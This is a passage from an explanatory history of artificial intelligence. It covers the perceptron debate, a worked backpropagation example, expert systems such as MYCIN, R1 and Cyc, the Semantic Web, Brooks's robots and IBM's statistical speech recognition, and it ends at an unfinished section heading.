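The story changed again once neural networks had recovered. In 1981 Minsky told an interviewer that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared before his and Papert's book "put a stop to those". In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert objected to the fairytale role that the standard history gave him. He wrote that AI researchers had appropriated the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad", and that over half of it contained findings in the perceptron's favour. Some later versions go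 further than either man did. Triple Ampersand (2020) describes a common belief that the book stopped AI research for a decade and a half, although symbolic AI was well established during those years.

### How backpropagation trains a hidden unit

The perceptron rule can't train hidden units because the examples give the right answer only for the output. Backpropagation solves this problem by estimating how much each hidden unit contributed to the output's error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in a 1986 *Nature* article.

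Backpropagation requires units that respond gradually, because a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on the output of a unit that jumps from 0 to 1. A gradual unit commonly subtracts its threshold from the sum of its weighted inputs and puts the result, x, into the formula 1/(1 + e^−x), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

In this example, the exclusive-or network from above has smooth units. The hidden unit has two input weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, but its connection to the output is now too weak, at −1 instead of −2. When both inputs are on, the correct output is 0. The hidden unit receives 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which the formula turns into 0.62. The output unit receives 1 + 1 − 0.62 − 0.5 = 0.88, which gives an output of 0.71.

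The correction starts at the output, where the error is 0 − 0.71 = −0.71. Multiplying the error by the slope of the curve at that point, 0.71 × 0.29, gives an error signal of about −0.15. Multiplying that signal by the connecting weight, −1, and by the hidden unit's slope, 0.62 × 0.38, gives the hidden unit's share, about +0.03. The share is positive because the hidden unit suppresses the output, so a more active hidden unit would have brought the output closer to 0.

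Each weight then changes by the error signal of the unit it leads to, multiplied by the activity coming through it and by a step size, here 1. The weight from the hidden unit to the output goes from −1 to about −1.09, the hidden unit's input weights rise from 1 to about 1.03, and the weights directly from the inputs to the output fall from 1 to about 0.85. If the thresholds change in the same way, the network's wrong answer drops from 0.71 to 0.59.

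This step makes the hidden unit respond more strongly when both inputs are on, although nobody specified that it should detect that case. Training repeats the procedure many times over all four cases. Unlike Rosenblatt's rule, the procedure is not guaranteed to find a solution, because it can get stuck at weights where every small change makes the error worse, even though much better weights exist.

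Before backpropagation caught on, Hinton and two colleagues had published another method for training hidden units, the Boltzmann machine, in 1985. Backpropagation became the most successful such method and brought researchers back to neural networks in the late 1980s. According to Communications of the ACM, most of this revival took place outside the leading AI centres. Neural networks were respectable again but did not yet lead the field. In 1995 they filled one of the 27 chapters in what became the standard AI textbook. They lost favour again before their breakthrough in 2012.

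### Was it reasonable to give up?

Limited hardware and data were good reasons not to build larger perceptrons in the 1960s. The Mark I's motors and dials already took up a room, and a machine with thousands of adjustable weights would have been impractically large. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through ONR, told Olazaran that a big machine would have been pointless before modern microchips. A commenter on the online essay *The Perceptron Controversy* similarly points to cost, since chips were expensive and neural hardware needs many circuits working at once, while an ordinary computer reuses one small calculating circuit for every task. Data was scarce too. Bell Labs' early success in reading handwritten digits, which began in the mid-1980s, relied on examples from the US Postal Service.

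Hardware is a weaker excuse for neglecting the training problem. Papert remarked in 1988 that the new experiments were so small that researchers could easily have run them in 1970. He meant this as a criticism, since success on toy problems didn't show that the method would work on large ones. But small experiments would have been enough to show that hidden units could learn.

Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out a way to train multilayer networks in the early 1970s, using a form of backpropagation. He took it to Minsky, who was unimpressed. His thesis committee didn't consider its use in neural networks sufficient for a doctorate, so he applied it to political forecasting. Minsky later confirmed that Werbos had had the idea, but still thought little of it, because it typically took 100,000 repetitions, could get stuck and had seemed impractical on the computers of the time.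 These were fair objections to using the method in 1971, but they didn't justify ending research on it.

The field therefore had good reasons to stop funding bigger single-layer machines, but much weaker reasons to abandon neural networks altogether. For this reason, a method's loss of dominance is weak evidence that its basic idea is wrong. The single-layer perceptron, however, never regained its dominance. The networks that returned in the 1980s had hidden layers, smoother activation functions and a different learning rule, and they could do what Minsky and Papert had proved impossible for the original design.

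## Expert systems and ontologies, from 1970 to today

While neural networks were out of favour, symbolic AI changed direction. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, a former doctoral student of Herbert Simon's, concluded that general problem solvers were weak because they contained so little knowledge of any one subject. He proposed collecting what specialists know and writing it into the program. Programs built this way, called expert systems, became the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s. Some of their supporters expected the same approach, on a much larger scale, to produce machines with the full range of human knowledge.

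### The knowledge principle

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) set out the knowledge principle, which holds that a system performs a complex task well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". This knowledge includes facts, concepts, methods and rules of thumb. Lenat and Feigenbaum emphasized specific knowledge because they thought that most knowledge loses its power when it is made general enough for every subject. By then, Douglas Lenat was running a large AI project in Texas.

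They also suggested that intelligence needs no sophisticated, undiscovered reasoning method. In their view, AI researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough, and knowing when to use each one was just more knowledge.

Their main evidence was DENDRAL, a program that Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began in 1965. It worked out how the atoms in a molecule are joined together. A chemical formula gives only the number of each kind of atom, which usually leaves a huge number of possible structures. For the formula C20H43N, each new source of knowledge ruled some of them out:

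| Knowledge added | Structures still possible |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Number of bonds each kind of atom forms | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting NMR measurements | 1 |

The drop from a million candidate structures to one left nothing to search, but the last step is weaker evidence than it seems because it relied on new data as well as new knowledge. It used rules for interpreting NMR (nuclear magnetic resonance), a separate laboratory measurement, and those rules are useless without a reading from the sample.

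Lenat and Feigenbaum also estimated that a program could reach the level of an ordinary practitioner in many useful jobs with 50 to 1,000 if-then rules, and that about as many again would cover most of the rare cases. Specialists couldn't list all these rules in advance, but they could correct the program when it made a mistake, and each correction became a new rule.

### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

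In the 1970s, a group at Stanford developed MYCIN to advise doctors on serious bacterial infections, and it became the model for many later expert systems. Doctors often have to choose antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the bacteria. One of MYCIN's several hundred rules is roughly: if the organism is Gram-negative (a result from a standard stain), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

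The 0.6 is a certainty factor, which rates a conclusion from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true), with 0 meaning no evidence either way. The specialists who supplied the rules also supplied these numbers.

MYCIN worked backwards from a question, such as which organism was causing the infection. It looked for rules that could answer it and tried to establish their conditions from other rules or by asking the doctor. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, a record of a June 1978 session, opens with instructions that also cover answers the doctor isn't certain of.

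Suppose a doctor is sure about the stain and the shape, but only 0.8 certain that the organism grows without oxygen. MYCIN takes the lowest certainty among the conditions and multiplies it by the strength of the rule, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A second rule supports *Bacteroides* with a strength of 0.7 if the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body and the infection probably entered through the gut. If the doctor is certain of those conditions, this rule contributes the full 0.7. MYCIN combines two positive factors with this formula:

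combined certainty = first + second × (1 − first)

The result is 0.48 + 0.7 × 0.52, or about 0.84. In effect, the second rule removes 70% of the doubt the first one left. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total cannot exceed 1.

The formula treats each rule as a separate piece of evidence, so if two rules depend on nearly the same observation, MYCIN counts it twice. Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM describes confidence estimates in expert systems as the product of arbitrarily assigned rules. MYCIN's exact values may not have mattered much, since its builders found that rounding them coarsely seldom changed the recommended drugs.

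Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) emphasised that MYCIN could explain its recommendations and that specialists could easily correct its knowledge. A doctor who wanted to know why MYCIN was asking a question could see the rule it was trying to apply.

The Stanford group tested MYCIN's advice more carefully than most AI researchers of the time tested their systems. A first study, on blood infections, gave encouraging results, but *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979) acknowledges that they were hard to interpret, because the evaluators might have been biased in a study that was not blind and because they disagreed about the best treatment. In the next study, *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues collected treatments for ten cases of meningitis from MYCIN and nine human prescribers. Eight outside specialists then judged the treatments without knowing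 who or what had chosen them.

The eight specialists judged MYCIN's choices in ten cases and rated 65% of them acceptable, or 52 of 80 judgements. The five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, so the best of them received 50 favourable judgements. The test is good evidence that MYCIN could match specialists on this kind of case, but it is far too small to show that MYCIN was better.

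No hospital adopted MYCIN for routine care. A consultation could take half an hour of typing, and the program covered only a small part of medicine. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), a paper about the rise and fall of expert systems, adds the more general reason that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it didn't save much effort.

### R1 at Digital Equipment

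R1 had the commercial success that MYCIN lacked. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which later called it XCON. DEC built each VAX computer to order, and sales staff often forgot a cable or ordered components that didn't fit together. R1 checked each order, added missing parts and worked out where everything should go.

Unlike MYCIN, R1 worked forwards, from the order to a complete design. This approach suited computer configuration because at each stage the program usually had enough information to make the right choice and rarely had to undo an earlier one.

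*Someone Said This Would Happen*, a short page from A History of AI that cites no source for its figures, puts DEC's savings from R1 at $25 million a year. It also reports that R1 eventually needed 59 technical staff and still couldn't keep up with DEC's changing products. R1 started with fewer than 800 rules and had about 6,200 by 1987, and DEC's staff were changing around half of them every year.

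On these figures, R1 still appears to have saved DEC money. Even at $100,000 a person, a high estimate for the time, 59 people would have cost about $6 million a year, less than a quarter of the reported savings. But few companies had a problem as large and as well defined as DEC's, and a smaller system with the same maintenance burden could easily cost more than it saved.

### The boom of the 1980s

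According to Senator, investment in expert systems reached about $1 billion in 1985 alone. General Motors, General Electric, IBM and other large firms built systems for their own use. New companies such as Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference Corporation and the Carnegie Group offered consulting and sold "shells", expert systems with the rules taken out for buyers to fill with their own. Symbolics and its competitors sold workstations designed to run Lisp programs.

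Governments also funded this work. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme that cost around $400 million. Its engineers planned to build computers with many processors that would make logical deductions in parallel. These machines were supposed to draw on large stores of knowledge, translate between languages and hold conversations. Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that the United States could lose its lead in computing. The American response included the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative and MCC, a research consortium of computer firms based in Austin, Texas.

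The Japanese engineers built parallel machines and a programming language for them, but not computers that could converse or translate as planned. The main programme ended in 1992, and the ministry gave the software away. By then, ordinary computers had become much faster and few companies wanted computers designed specially for logic.

Some researchers had already discussed the risk that high expectations would end in disaster, at a session called "The Dark Ages of AI" at the main American AI conference in 1984. Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who wrote R1) asked the audience to imagine that within five years the big government programmes had produced nothing, the start-ups had all failed and researchers had hurriedly renamed their projects. According to A History of AI, events closely matched this scenario but took only three years.

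### Why the boom ended

Cheaper general-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo took away the market for Lisp machines, and Symbolics went bankrupt. The companies that sold shells had a different problem. Their customers still had to collect the knowledge and put it into a usable form, which was the main cost of an expert system and was called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Senator explains that customers wanted systems that already contained their industry's knowledge.

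Even after people had written the rules, expert systems were brittle, failing badly on problems slightly outside their subject. Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the example of a skin disease program that might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body. Expert systems lacked the general knowledge that human specialists can use when they reach the limits of their training, and usually couldn't detect that they had reached their own limits.

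Many project teams also misjudged the work their systems were meant to help with. Senator's example is an airline reservation that several employees change over a few days. Most of that job is keeping shared records correct, so the central technology is a database, and an AI program is useful only if it works closely with it. Stand-alone expert systems on unusual hardware worked poorly with databases.

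The specialist firms disappeared more slowly than the word "bust" suggests. The British company Logica bought the Carnegie Group in 1998, and another buyer took over Inference Corporation a year later. Teknowledge stopped operating between 2007 and 2010, while IntelliCorp moved its main product to personal computers and sold its assets only in 2019. The change was quicker in research, where combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after its 1986 peak, though it didn't reach its lowest point until about 1999, according to Communications of the ACM.

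### A comparison with the language model boom

Senator compares this episode with the current enthusiasm for language models. He measured research interest by counting papers with certain words in their titles at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference.

| AAAI conference | Words in the title | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | "Expert" or "expert system" | 8 |
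| 1982 | "Expert" or "expert system" | 9 |
| 2022 | "Large language model" or "LLM" | 1 |
| 2023 | "Large language model" or "LLM" | 2 |
| 2024 | "Large language model" or "LLM" | 72 |
| 2025 | "Large language model" or "LLM" | 264 |

He concludes that interest in language models dwarfs the earlier interest in expert systems. That is true of the number of papers, but the conference also grew from roughly a hundred papers in 1980 to about 3,000 accepted for 2025, so each method appears in around 8 or 9% of the titles. Titles are also a crude measure, since only four of the 23 papers that described applications in 1982 had "expert" in the title.

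Companies were still deploying expert systems after researchers had moved on, according to Senator's figures for a sister conference, which began in 1989 and accepted only systems already in use. "Expert" appeared in six of its 30 paper titles in 1989, eight of 21 in 1991 and five of 16 in 1994, by which time the word had vanished from titles at the research conference. Language models first appeared in the sister conference's papers in 2025, when four of nine titles mentioned them.

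Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In the first, people become disillusioned and funding disappears, as happened with expert systems. In the second, expectations gradually settle at a realistic level. The third is an "explosion", where the technology justifies the excitement and transforms the world, as the internet did. He hopes for the second but does not rule out the third for language models.

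The two booms share large investments, specialised hardware and ambitious promises, but these similarities do not show that the same causes are at work. Expert systems became expensive because people had to write and revise every rule, whereas a language model acquires most of its knowledge from text. Language models have other weaknesses, including errors that are hard to trace, but these need not lead to the same result. Senator himself notes that the companies now making AI hardware are among the richest in the world, while Lisp machines sold in small numbers, mainly to research laboratories.

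He also cites a finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilot projects were failing. This finding is weak evidence about the method, because pilots fail for many reasons, and he observes that expert system projects often failed for the same non-technical reasons as other software. He deliberately leaves aside whether language models can reason or will lead to AGI. His paper is therefore more useful as a warning about investment and exaggerated claims than as a forecast that another method will replace language models.

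### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

Lenat thought more knowledge would cure brittleness. In 1984 he started Cyc at MCC to give computers the everyday knowledge that people rarely state. It needed an ontology (a formal catalogue of the kinds of things in the world and the relations between them) and a huge number of facts and rules.

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to work through a one-volume encyclopaedia of about 30,000 articles, most of them a single paragraph. They expected this to take about 150 person-years, at one paragraph per person per day. For each article, the team would enter the facts and whatever the writer had assumed readers already knew.

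John McCarthy suggested two sentences that show how much writers leave out: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Readers understand that Wellington was alive when Napoleon died and that he heard the news. To infer this, a program needs a rule that people react only to events they know about, and another that only living people can learn of an event. It needs still more rules to explain why Wellington would have heard about the death, covering how news of famous people travels and his special interest in his old enemy.

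Cyc stores such knowledge as assertions in a formal language. A simple one, (isa Napoleon Person), places Napoleon in the category of persons. More complicated ones contain variables, so a single rule about death applies to every person. Many assertions are true only by default. For example, Cyc can infer that a bird flies until it has information that the bird is a penguin.

Cyc contains millions of assertions, so some unavoidably contradict each other. In Tolstoy's novel *War and Peace*, for example, Pierre Bezukhov plans to kill Napoleon, but Pierre never existed. Cyc therefore puts each assertion in a context, which its builders call a microtheory. Only assertions that apply in the same context have to agree. The context for the novel can reuse facts from the context for European history, such as Napoleon being emperor, and add Pierre without changing the history. Other contexts cover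 particular periods, professions or religious beliefs.

A general logic program was very slow at drawing conclusions from so many assertions, so Cyc's engineers wrote faster programs for particular kinds of question, eventually more than a thousand. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion in 1987 that reasoning methods were no longer a serious obstacle.

Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the work to have three stages. People would first enter knowledge by hand. Once the system knew enough, it would learn faster by reading, and once it had caught up with human knowledge, it would learn by doing its own research. They thought the first two stages might take about a decade each. Lenat (1995) later wrote that people had to "prime the pump" with about a million hand-written axioms before a machine could learn much for itself.

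The figure of a million had several sources, including an estimate by Marvin Minsky. He supposed that people form four lasting memories every waking hour, which comes to about 800,000 over the roughly 200,000 hours between birth and age 21.

| Forecast made in | What Lenat and his colleagues expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Large gains from under a million frames (descriptions of concepts), after about ten years, 200 person-years and $50 million | About 30 million assertions after almost 40 years, 2,000 person-years and $200 million |
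| 1990 | Cyc would know enough by 1995 to learn mainly by reading | People were still entering most of its knowledge long after 1995 |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, with help from the public | Less than a third of that number by the early 2020s |

Each frame contains many assertions, so the 30 million assertions can't be compared directly with the million frames. Labour is easier to compare, and it came to ten times the estimate. The dollar cost was four times the estimate, or less after adjusting for inflation.

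### The arguments over Cyc

People who reject Lenat's method can still accept his reason for trying it. In an obituary, *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, the mathematician and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram (2023) wholeheartedly agreed that AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world. He described the decision to encode that knowledge in logic as a classic approach that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised.

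Cyc also had paying customers. By 2016, Lenat considered it largely finished, and a company called Lucid was selling applications based on it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Lucid worked with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type in a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and the system was supposed to explain why it chose each patient. Clear explanations are an advantage in medicine, but the account of how well the system worked came from Lucid's chief executive, not from an independent test.

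The most detailed case against Cyc is an essay by Yuxi Liu, who searched archives of material that had mostly disappeared from the web. *Obituary for Cyc* (mjtsai, 2025) reprints the essay's conclusion that the attempt to build general intelligence by scaling up symbolic logic "has failed", despite Lenat's repeated predictions of a breakthrough. Liu found no sign that Cyc's common sense gave it an advantage over ordinary business software, and found no results on public benchmarks.

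The lack of published results leaves little reason to believe that Cyc ever did anything impressive, though it isn't proof, because Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the 1990s, kept most of its work secret. In 1985, Lenat and colleagues had proposed a sensible test, which was to connect Cyc to other AI programs and measure how much those programs improved. But they had also said in advance that if there was no improvement, Cyc might still be too small. They could explain any disappointing result this way, so none could count against the basic idea, and they could always move the deadline.

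Lenat sometimes described Cyc as unlikely to succeed. The profile *Doug Lenat* quotes him asking how many people ever have "a 2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works", and urging those who get one to take it. A project with those odds can be worth trying even though it will probably fail. However, his published timetables made success seem much more likely.

Part of the argument is now settled, because current language models easily handle sentences that are ambiguous without background knowledge, and they learned to do so mainly by predicting text. Lenat and Feigenbaum had used the sentence "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York" to show that a program must know about statues and air travel to work out who was flying. They concluded that people would have to enter this knowledge by hand first. In 1995 Lenat added that statistics about which words occur together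 could not resolve such ambiguities.

Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that understanding language takes an enormous amount of knowledge, but wrong about how a machine could get it. They had listed the alternative, "If only our neural net were big enough," among the wishful ideas of researchers who wanted an elegant solution.

### The Semantic Web

Cyc depended on one organisation to write everything down. In 2001 James Hendler, Ora Lassila and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, proposed spreading the work among everyone who published a website. Each site would carry both text for human readers and statements that software could process. Programs could then combine information from many sites. In the proposal's opening example, they arrange a parent's physiotherapy appointments.

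The basic unit is a triple, a statement with a subject, a relation and an object. Suppose that several websites have published these:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Shah | specialises in | hand therapy |
| Dr Shah | works at | Elm Clinic |
| Elm Clinic | is in | Leeds |
| Dr Novak | specialises in | physiotherapy |
| Dr Novak | works at | Oak Clinic |
| Oak Clinic | is in | York |
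| Hand therapy | is a kind of | physiotherapy |

To find a user a physiotherapist in Leeds, the program searches for any X and Y such that X specialises in physiotherapy, X works at Y, and Y is in Leeds. Dr Novak matches the first condition directly. Dr Shah matches it because of the last triple, which belongs to an ontology and lets the program treat hand therapy as physiotherapy. Dr Shah works at Elm Clinic and Dr Novak at Oak Clinic. Only Elm Clinic is in Leeds, so the program returns Dr Shah, although her own page may never mention physiotherapy.

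For this to work across the web, every site has to identify the same person, place or relation in the same way. Web addresses can serve as unique names, but they don't make people agree on categories. One site may treat a clinic as a building and another as an organisation, and a program that combines their triples could conclude that a building employs doctors. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected a version of this problem when people tried to join separate expert systems, since each system simplifies the world in its own way.

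Few people annotated their pages by hand, mostly because publishers did the work while the benefit went to users of software that hardly existed yet. Developers had little reason to write that software while so few pages carried triples. Dishonest publishers could also add false statements to attract visitors, as they had done with the hidden keywords that early search engines relied on. Google's PageRank avoided most of this trouble by ranking pages using the links between them, which people had already made for their own purposes.

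Annotation spread much further once publishers got something in return. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo introduced schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing recipes, events, products and other things. If a site used it, search results could show the site's ratings or cooking times. One of its creators, Ramanathan Guha, had helped lead Cyc in its early years. In 2015 he and two colleagues found schema.org descriptions on almost a third of a sample of 10 billion pages. Software generates most of these descriptions from a site's database, so the publisher seldom has to write a triple. The vocabulary is also far simpler than Cyc's and supports very little reasoning.

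### What is still in use

Businesses still run large numbers of if-then rules. Banks use them to check loan applications, and insurers use them to decide which claims need a closer look. Senator points out that Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products, so a firm no longer needed a separate expert system. Rules suit these tasks because the company or a regulator has already decided what should happen in each case, so nobody has to extract the knowledge from an expert's intuition.

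Medicine also still uses ontologies. SNOMED CT, which hospitals in many countries use for patient records, defines more than 350,000 concepts and the relations between them. A researcher who searches for lung infections can find patients whose doctors recorded bacterial pneumonia, because SNOMED CT classifies it as a lung infection. Biologists similarly use the Gene Ontology to describe what genes do. Both projects avoid two of Cyc's main difficulties because each covers a limited subject and has paid specialists to maintain it.

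The largest descendants of this work are knowledge graphs, which are collections of triples about people, places and other things. Google introduced one in 2012 with 500 million entries and 3.5 billion facts. It supplies the information in the boxes beside search results, such as a politician's date of birth. Much of its content came from Wikipedia and from Freebase, a database that volunteers helped build. Google's graph started with a hundred times as many facts as Cyc had assertions a decade later, but most of them were simple statements about particular things, not general rules about how the world works.

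Some companies now connect knowledge graphs to language models. In one arrangement, the model translates a user's question into a formal query, the graph returns the matching facts, and the model states them in ordinary language. This helps with information that changes often or was missing from the model's training data, such as a company's current list of suppliers. Language models can also draft triples from documents, which removes much of the manual work that held back expert systems. People still have to check the triples for errors.

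Some systems depend on ontologies and knowledge graphs more than others. A hospital's record searches would fail without the medical ontology behind them, but a chatbot can answer most questions without any knowledge graph. Some researchers still want something closer to Lenat's original goal. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) call for a new general-purpose store of knowledge and cite Cyc as the precedent. The more than 30 signatories include Hendler and Denny Vrandečić, the founder of Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that volunteers edit.

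## Statistical learning and the victory of deep learning, 1986 to 2018

Two years after Lenat started Cyc, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks began to argue that a robot could behave intelligently without any central store of knowledge. His criticism helped weaken symbolic AI's dominance, but his own method never replaced it. The field turned instead to statistical learning, in which programs estimate numbers from data rather than follow rules people have written. Speech engineers at IBM had used statistical learning since the 1970s, and by 2000 it dominated most research on language. From about 2012, deep neural networks displaced the other ways of learning from data.

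### Brooks's robots

The robot Shakey built a model of its surroundings, used the model to plan its actions and then carried out the plan. Brooks (1991) pointed out in *Intelligence without Reason* that Shakey and its successors relied on large computers outside the robot and worked mostly in places where nothing moved. Where things did move, the model could be out of date before the robot had finished planning.

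Brooks had proposed an alternative in 1986, the subsumption architecture, in which layers of simple behaviours run at the same time and connect the robot's sensors to its motors. The lowest layer turns the robot away from anything close. The next makes it wander, choosing a new random direction about every ten seconds. A third looks for a distant open space and steers towards it, overriding the random directions while it does so.

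Suppose the robot is heading for a doorway when someone steps in front of it. The lowest layer pushes it sideways while the third keeps steering toward the doorway, so the robot curves around the person. The program has no map of the room and no record that a person is there. If the third layer fails, the robot goes back to wandering without bumping into things.

Wooldridge (2021), in *Hitting the Books*, describes the period as a crisis of the kind Kuhn wrote about. Brooks's ideas felt like heresy to Wooldridge, who was then a student. Brooks dismissed the simulated block-stacking problems used in planning research because they left out perception, the hard part of moving real blocks. At a large AI conference in Australia in 1991, doctoral students from Stanford and MIT got into a shouting match over the issue. Moderates on Brooks's side still saw a supporting role for reasoning and representation,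 while others rejected them completely.

In his reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni accepted that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that operating systems and databases would serve as well as physical environments and cost much less to experiment with. The philosopher William Rapaport raised a more basic objection in his lecture notes (Rapaport (2003), *Brooks*), arguing that remembering, reasoning and taking advice all require concepts, and therefore representations. Brooks later complained that people had misread him. In a passage that Jordanous (2020) quotes in *Intelligence without Representation*, he says he rejected traditional AI representation schemes and explicit goals inside the machine, but allowed "partial models of the world". This position is easier to defend, but it doesn't settle how complete a partial model can become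 before it resembles what he had rejected.

Brooks and his students founded iRobot, which launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002 and sold millions. Early Roombas worked without a map. They followed walls, changed direction when they hit something and eventually crossed most of the floor by chance. In 2015, iRobot introduced a Roomba that used a camera to build a map, so that it could clean in straight rows and return to places it had missed. Floor cleaning suits Brooks's approach about as well as any task could, but even there a central model proved useful once cameras and processors were cheap enough.

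Layered control never accounted for most of the field's papers or funding, so its decline isn't an example of a dominant method being overturned. Robotics absorbed it, as many later robots combined fast reactions at the bottom with a planner on top. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that Brooks recently wrote, "Embodied AI is having its moment in the sun now". Interest in giving AI a body has revived, but most of the new robots run on large trained networks rather than hand-designed layers.

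### How IBM chose between sentences

In the 1970s, most researchers working on language thought a program would need a lot of knowledge to understand it. A favourite example was the pair "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To tell that "flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun in the second, a program apparently has to know that fruit flies exist and time flies don't.

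Frederick Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM ignored this advice. According to Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM, the company hoped that speech recognition would create a market for its mainframes. The group needed a huge amount of English text, but little existed in electronic form at the time. Its best source was IBM's own lawyers, who had transcribed 100 million words of documents while defending the company in an antitrust case.

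IBM's recogniser scored each candidate sentence on how well it matched the sounds and how likely anyone was to say it, then multiplied the two scores. The first score came from a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a series of short states that the program can't observe directly, such as the beginning or middle of a vowel. Each state has a probability of producing each sound, and the program adjusts these probabilities to fit recordings whose words are known.

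The second score came from counting word sequences, or n-grams. In an invented collection of text, "two" occurs 50,000 times and the next word is "pears" in 10 of those cases, so the probability of "pears" after "two" is 10/50,000, or 0.0002. Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives the probability of the sentence. Suppose the recogniser has to choose between these three:

| Candidate | Match with the sounds | Probability of the words, step by step | Words (per billion) | Combined score |
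|---|---|---|---|---|
| he ate two pears | 0.3 | 0.005 × 0.05 × 0.0002 | 50 | 15 |
| he hate two pears | 0.4 | 0.00001 × 0.001 × 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.0008 |
| he ate two pairs | 0.3 | 0.005 × 0.05 × 0.002 | 500 | 150 |

"He hate two pears" matches the sounds best, but the counts rule it out without the help of grammar. Because "two pairs" is more common than "two pears", the counts also lead the program to the wrong output, "he ate two pairs".

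Counting longer sequences corrects this. If "ate two" occurs 100 times and "pears" follows it twice, the probability of "pears" after "ate two" is 0.02. "Pairs" never follows "ate two" in this collection, but the sequence may still be possible, so engineers give it a small probability, perhaps 0.0001. "Pears" is now 200 times as probable as "pairs", although the program still has no information about what people eat.

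The linguist Noam Chomsky explained in the 1950s why counting word sequences can never give a complete account of language. In "the pears that he bought at the market were ripe", the verb has to agree with a noun seven words earlier. A program that counts three-word sequences predicts the verb from "the market" alone, and will probably choose "was". However long the sequences are, someone can write a sentence whose connected words are further apart.

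By 1984 the IBM system could reliably transcribe sentences from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though each one took a mainframe all night. The group then applied the same idea to translation. To translate a French sentence, the program looked for the English sentence that maximized the product of two probabilities: the probability that someone would write the English sentence, and the probability that the French sentence would be its translation. It estimated the second from the proceedings of Canada's parliament, which exist in both languages. If "maison" regularly appeared in the French where "house" appeared in the English, the program raised the probability that one translated the other.

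Jelinek liked to joke that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. IBM didn't regard any of this work as AI, even though ARPA had funded speech recognition as an AI programme in the 1970s. The method that displaced AI's hand-written grammars therefore developed largely outside the field.

### How shared tests settled arguments

Computational linguistics shifted quickly to statistical methods. Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, cites an analysis of 16,500 papers in the field that dates the start of the shift to 1988. Kenneth Church wrote one of the two papers that began it. He and Mark Liberman later recalled that the field's main conference had very few statistical papers in 1990 and very few non-statistical ones ten years later (Church and Liberman (2021), *The Future of Computational Linguistics*).

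Church recalls that the motives were practical. The field was in a funding winter, and researchers had spent years on problems that were too hard. He and his allies suggested easier ones, such as labelling each word as a noun or a verb, that gave reliable results with the newly available text. They wanted only "a seat at the table". Church replies to Chomsky's objection that programs designed to handle unusual long-distance connections between words tended to get a few rare sentences right and more of the ordinary ones wrong.

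Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 language researchers about this and later changes. The oldest remembered a small community at a few American universities, where everybody knew one another and DARPA (formerly ARPA) asked for no particular results. Researchers demonstrated their work on toy problems, and one recalled that the measure of success was "Oh my God it does that?"

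Benchmarks replaced the demonstrations. In a benchmark, everyone trains their program on the same examples, tests it on a separate shared set, and uses the same scoring method. The Penn Treebank, released in 1993, became the standard benchmark for grammar. It included about a million words from the Wall Street Journal, and people had marked the grammatical structure of every sentence. A program's score depended on how many phrases it identified correctly. Researchers with incompatible theories of grammar could now find out within an afternoon whose program did better. Linguists were still needed to mark up the sentences, but their knowledge now entered the program as examples instead of rules.

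DARPA made these scores a condition of funding. One interviewee blamed Anthony Tether, who became its director in 2001 and wanted to see the metrics every year, although others remembered earlier officials making similar demands. Some interviewees thought the requirement had denied funding to ideas that didn't score well immediately, including neural networks, which they said remained in recession until 2011. Others said it had freed the field from methods that people liked for their elegance but that didn't work.

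Church and Liberman report nearly the opposite view, that researchers had been slow to accept neural networks because they had no way to check whether the networks were any good. Both accounts could be right. A yearly test counts against a method while it needs more computing power than anyone has, but makes its lead very hard to deny once that power is available. It is harder to tell from interviews how much of the delay was due to funding, especially since Gururaja and colleagues spoke only to people whose careers had survived.

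### Church's pendulum

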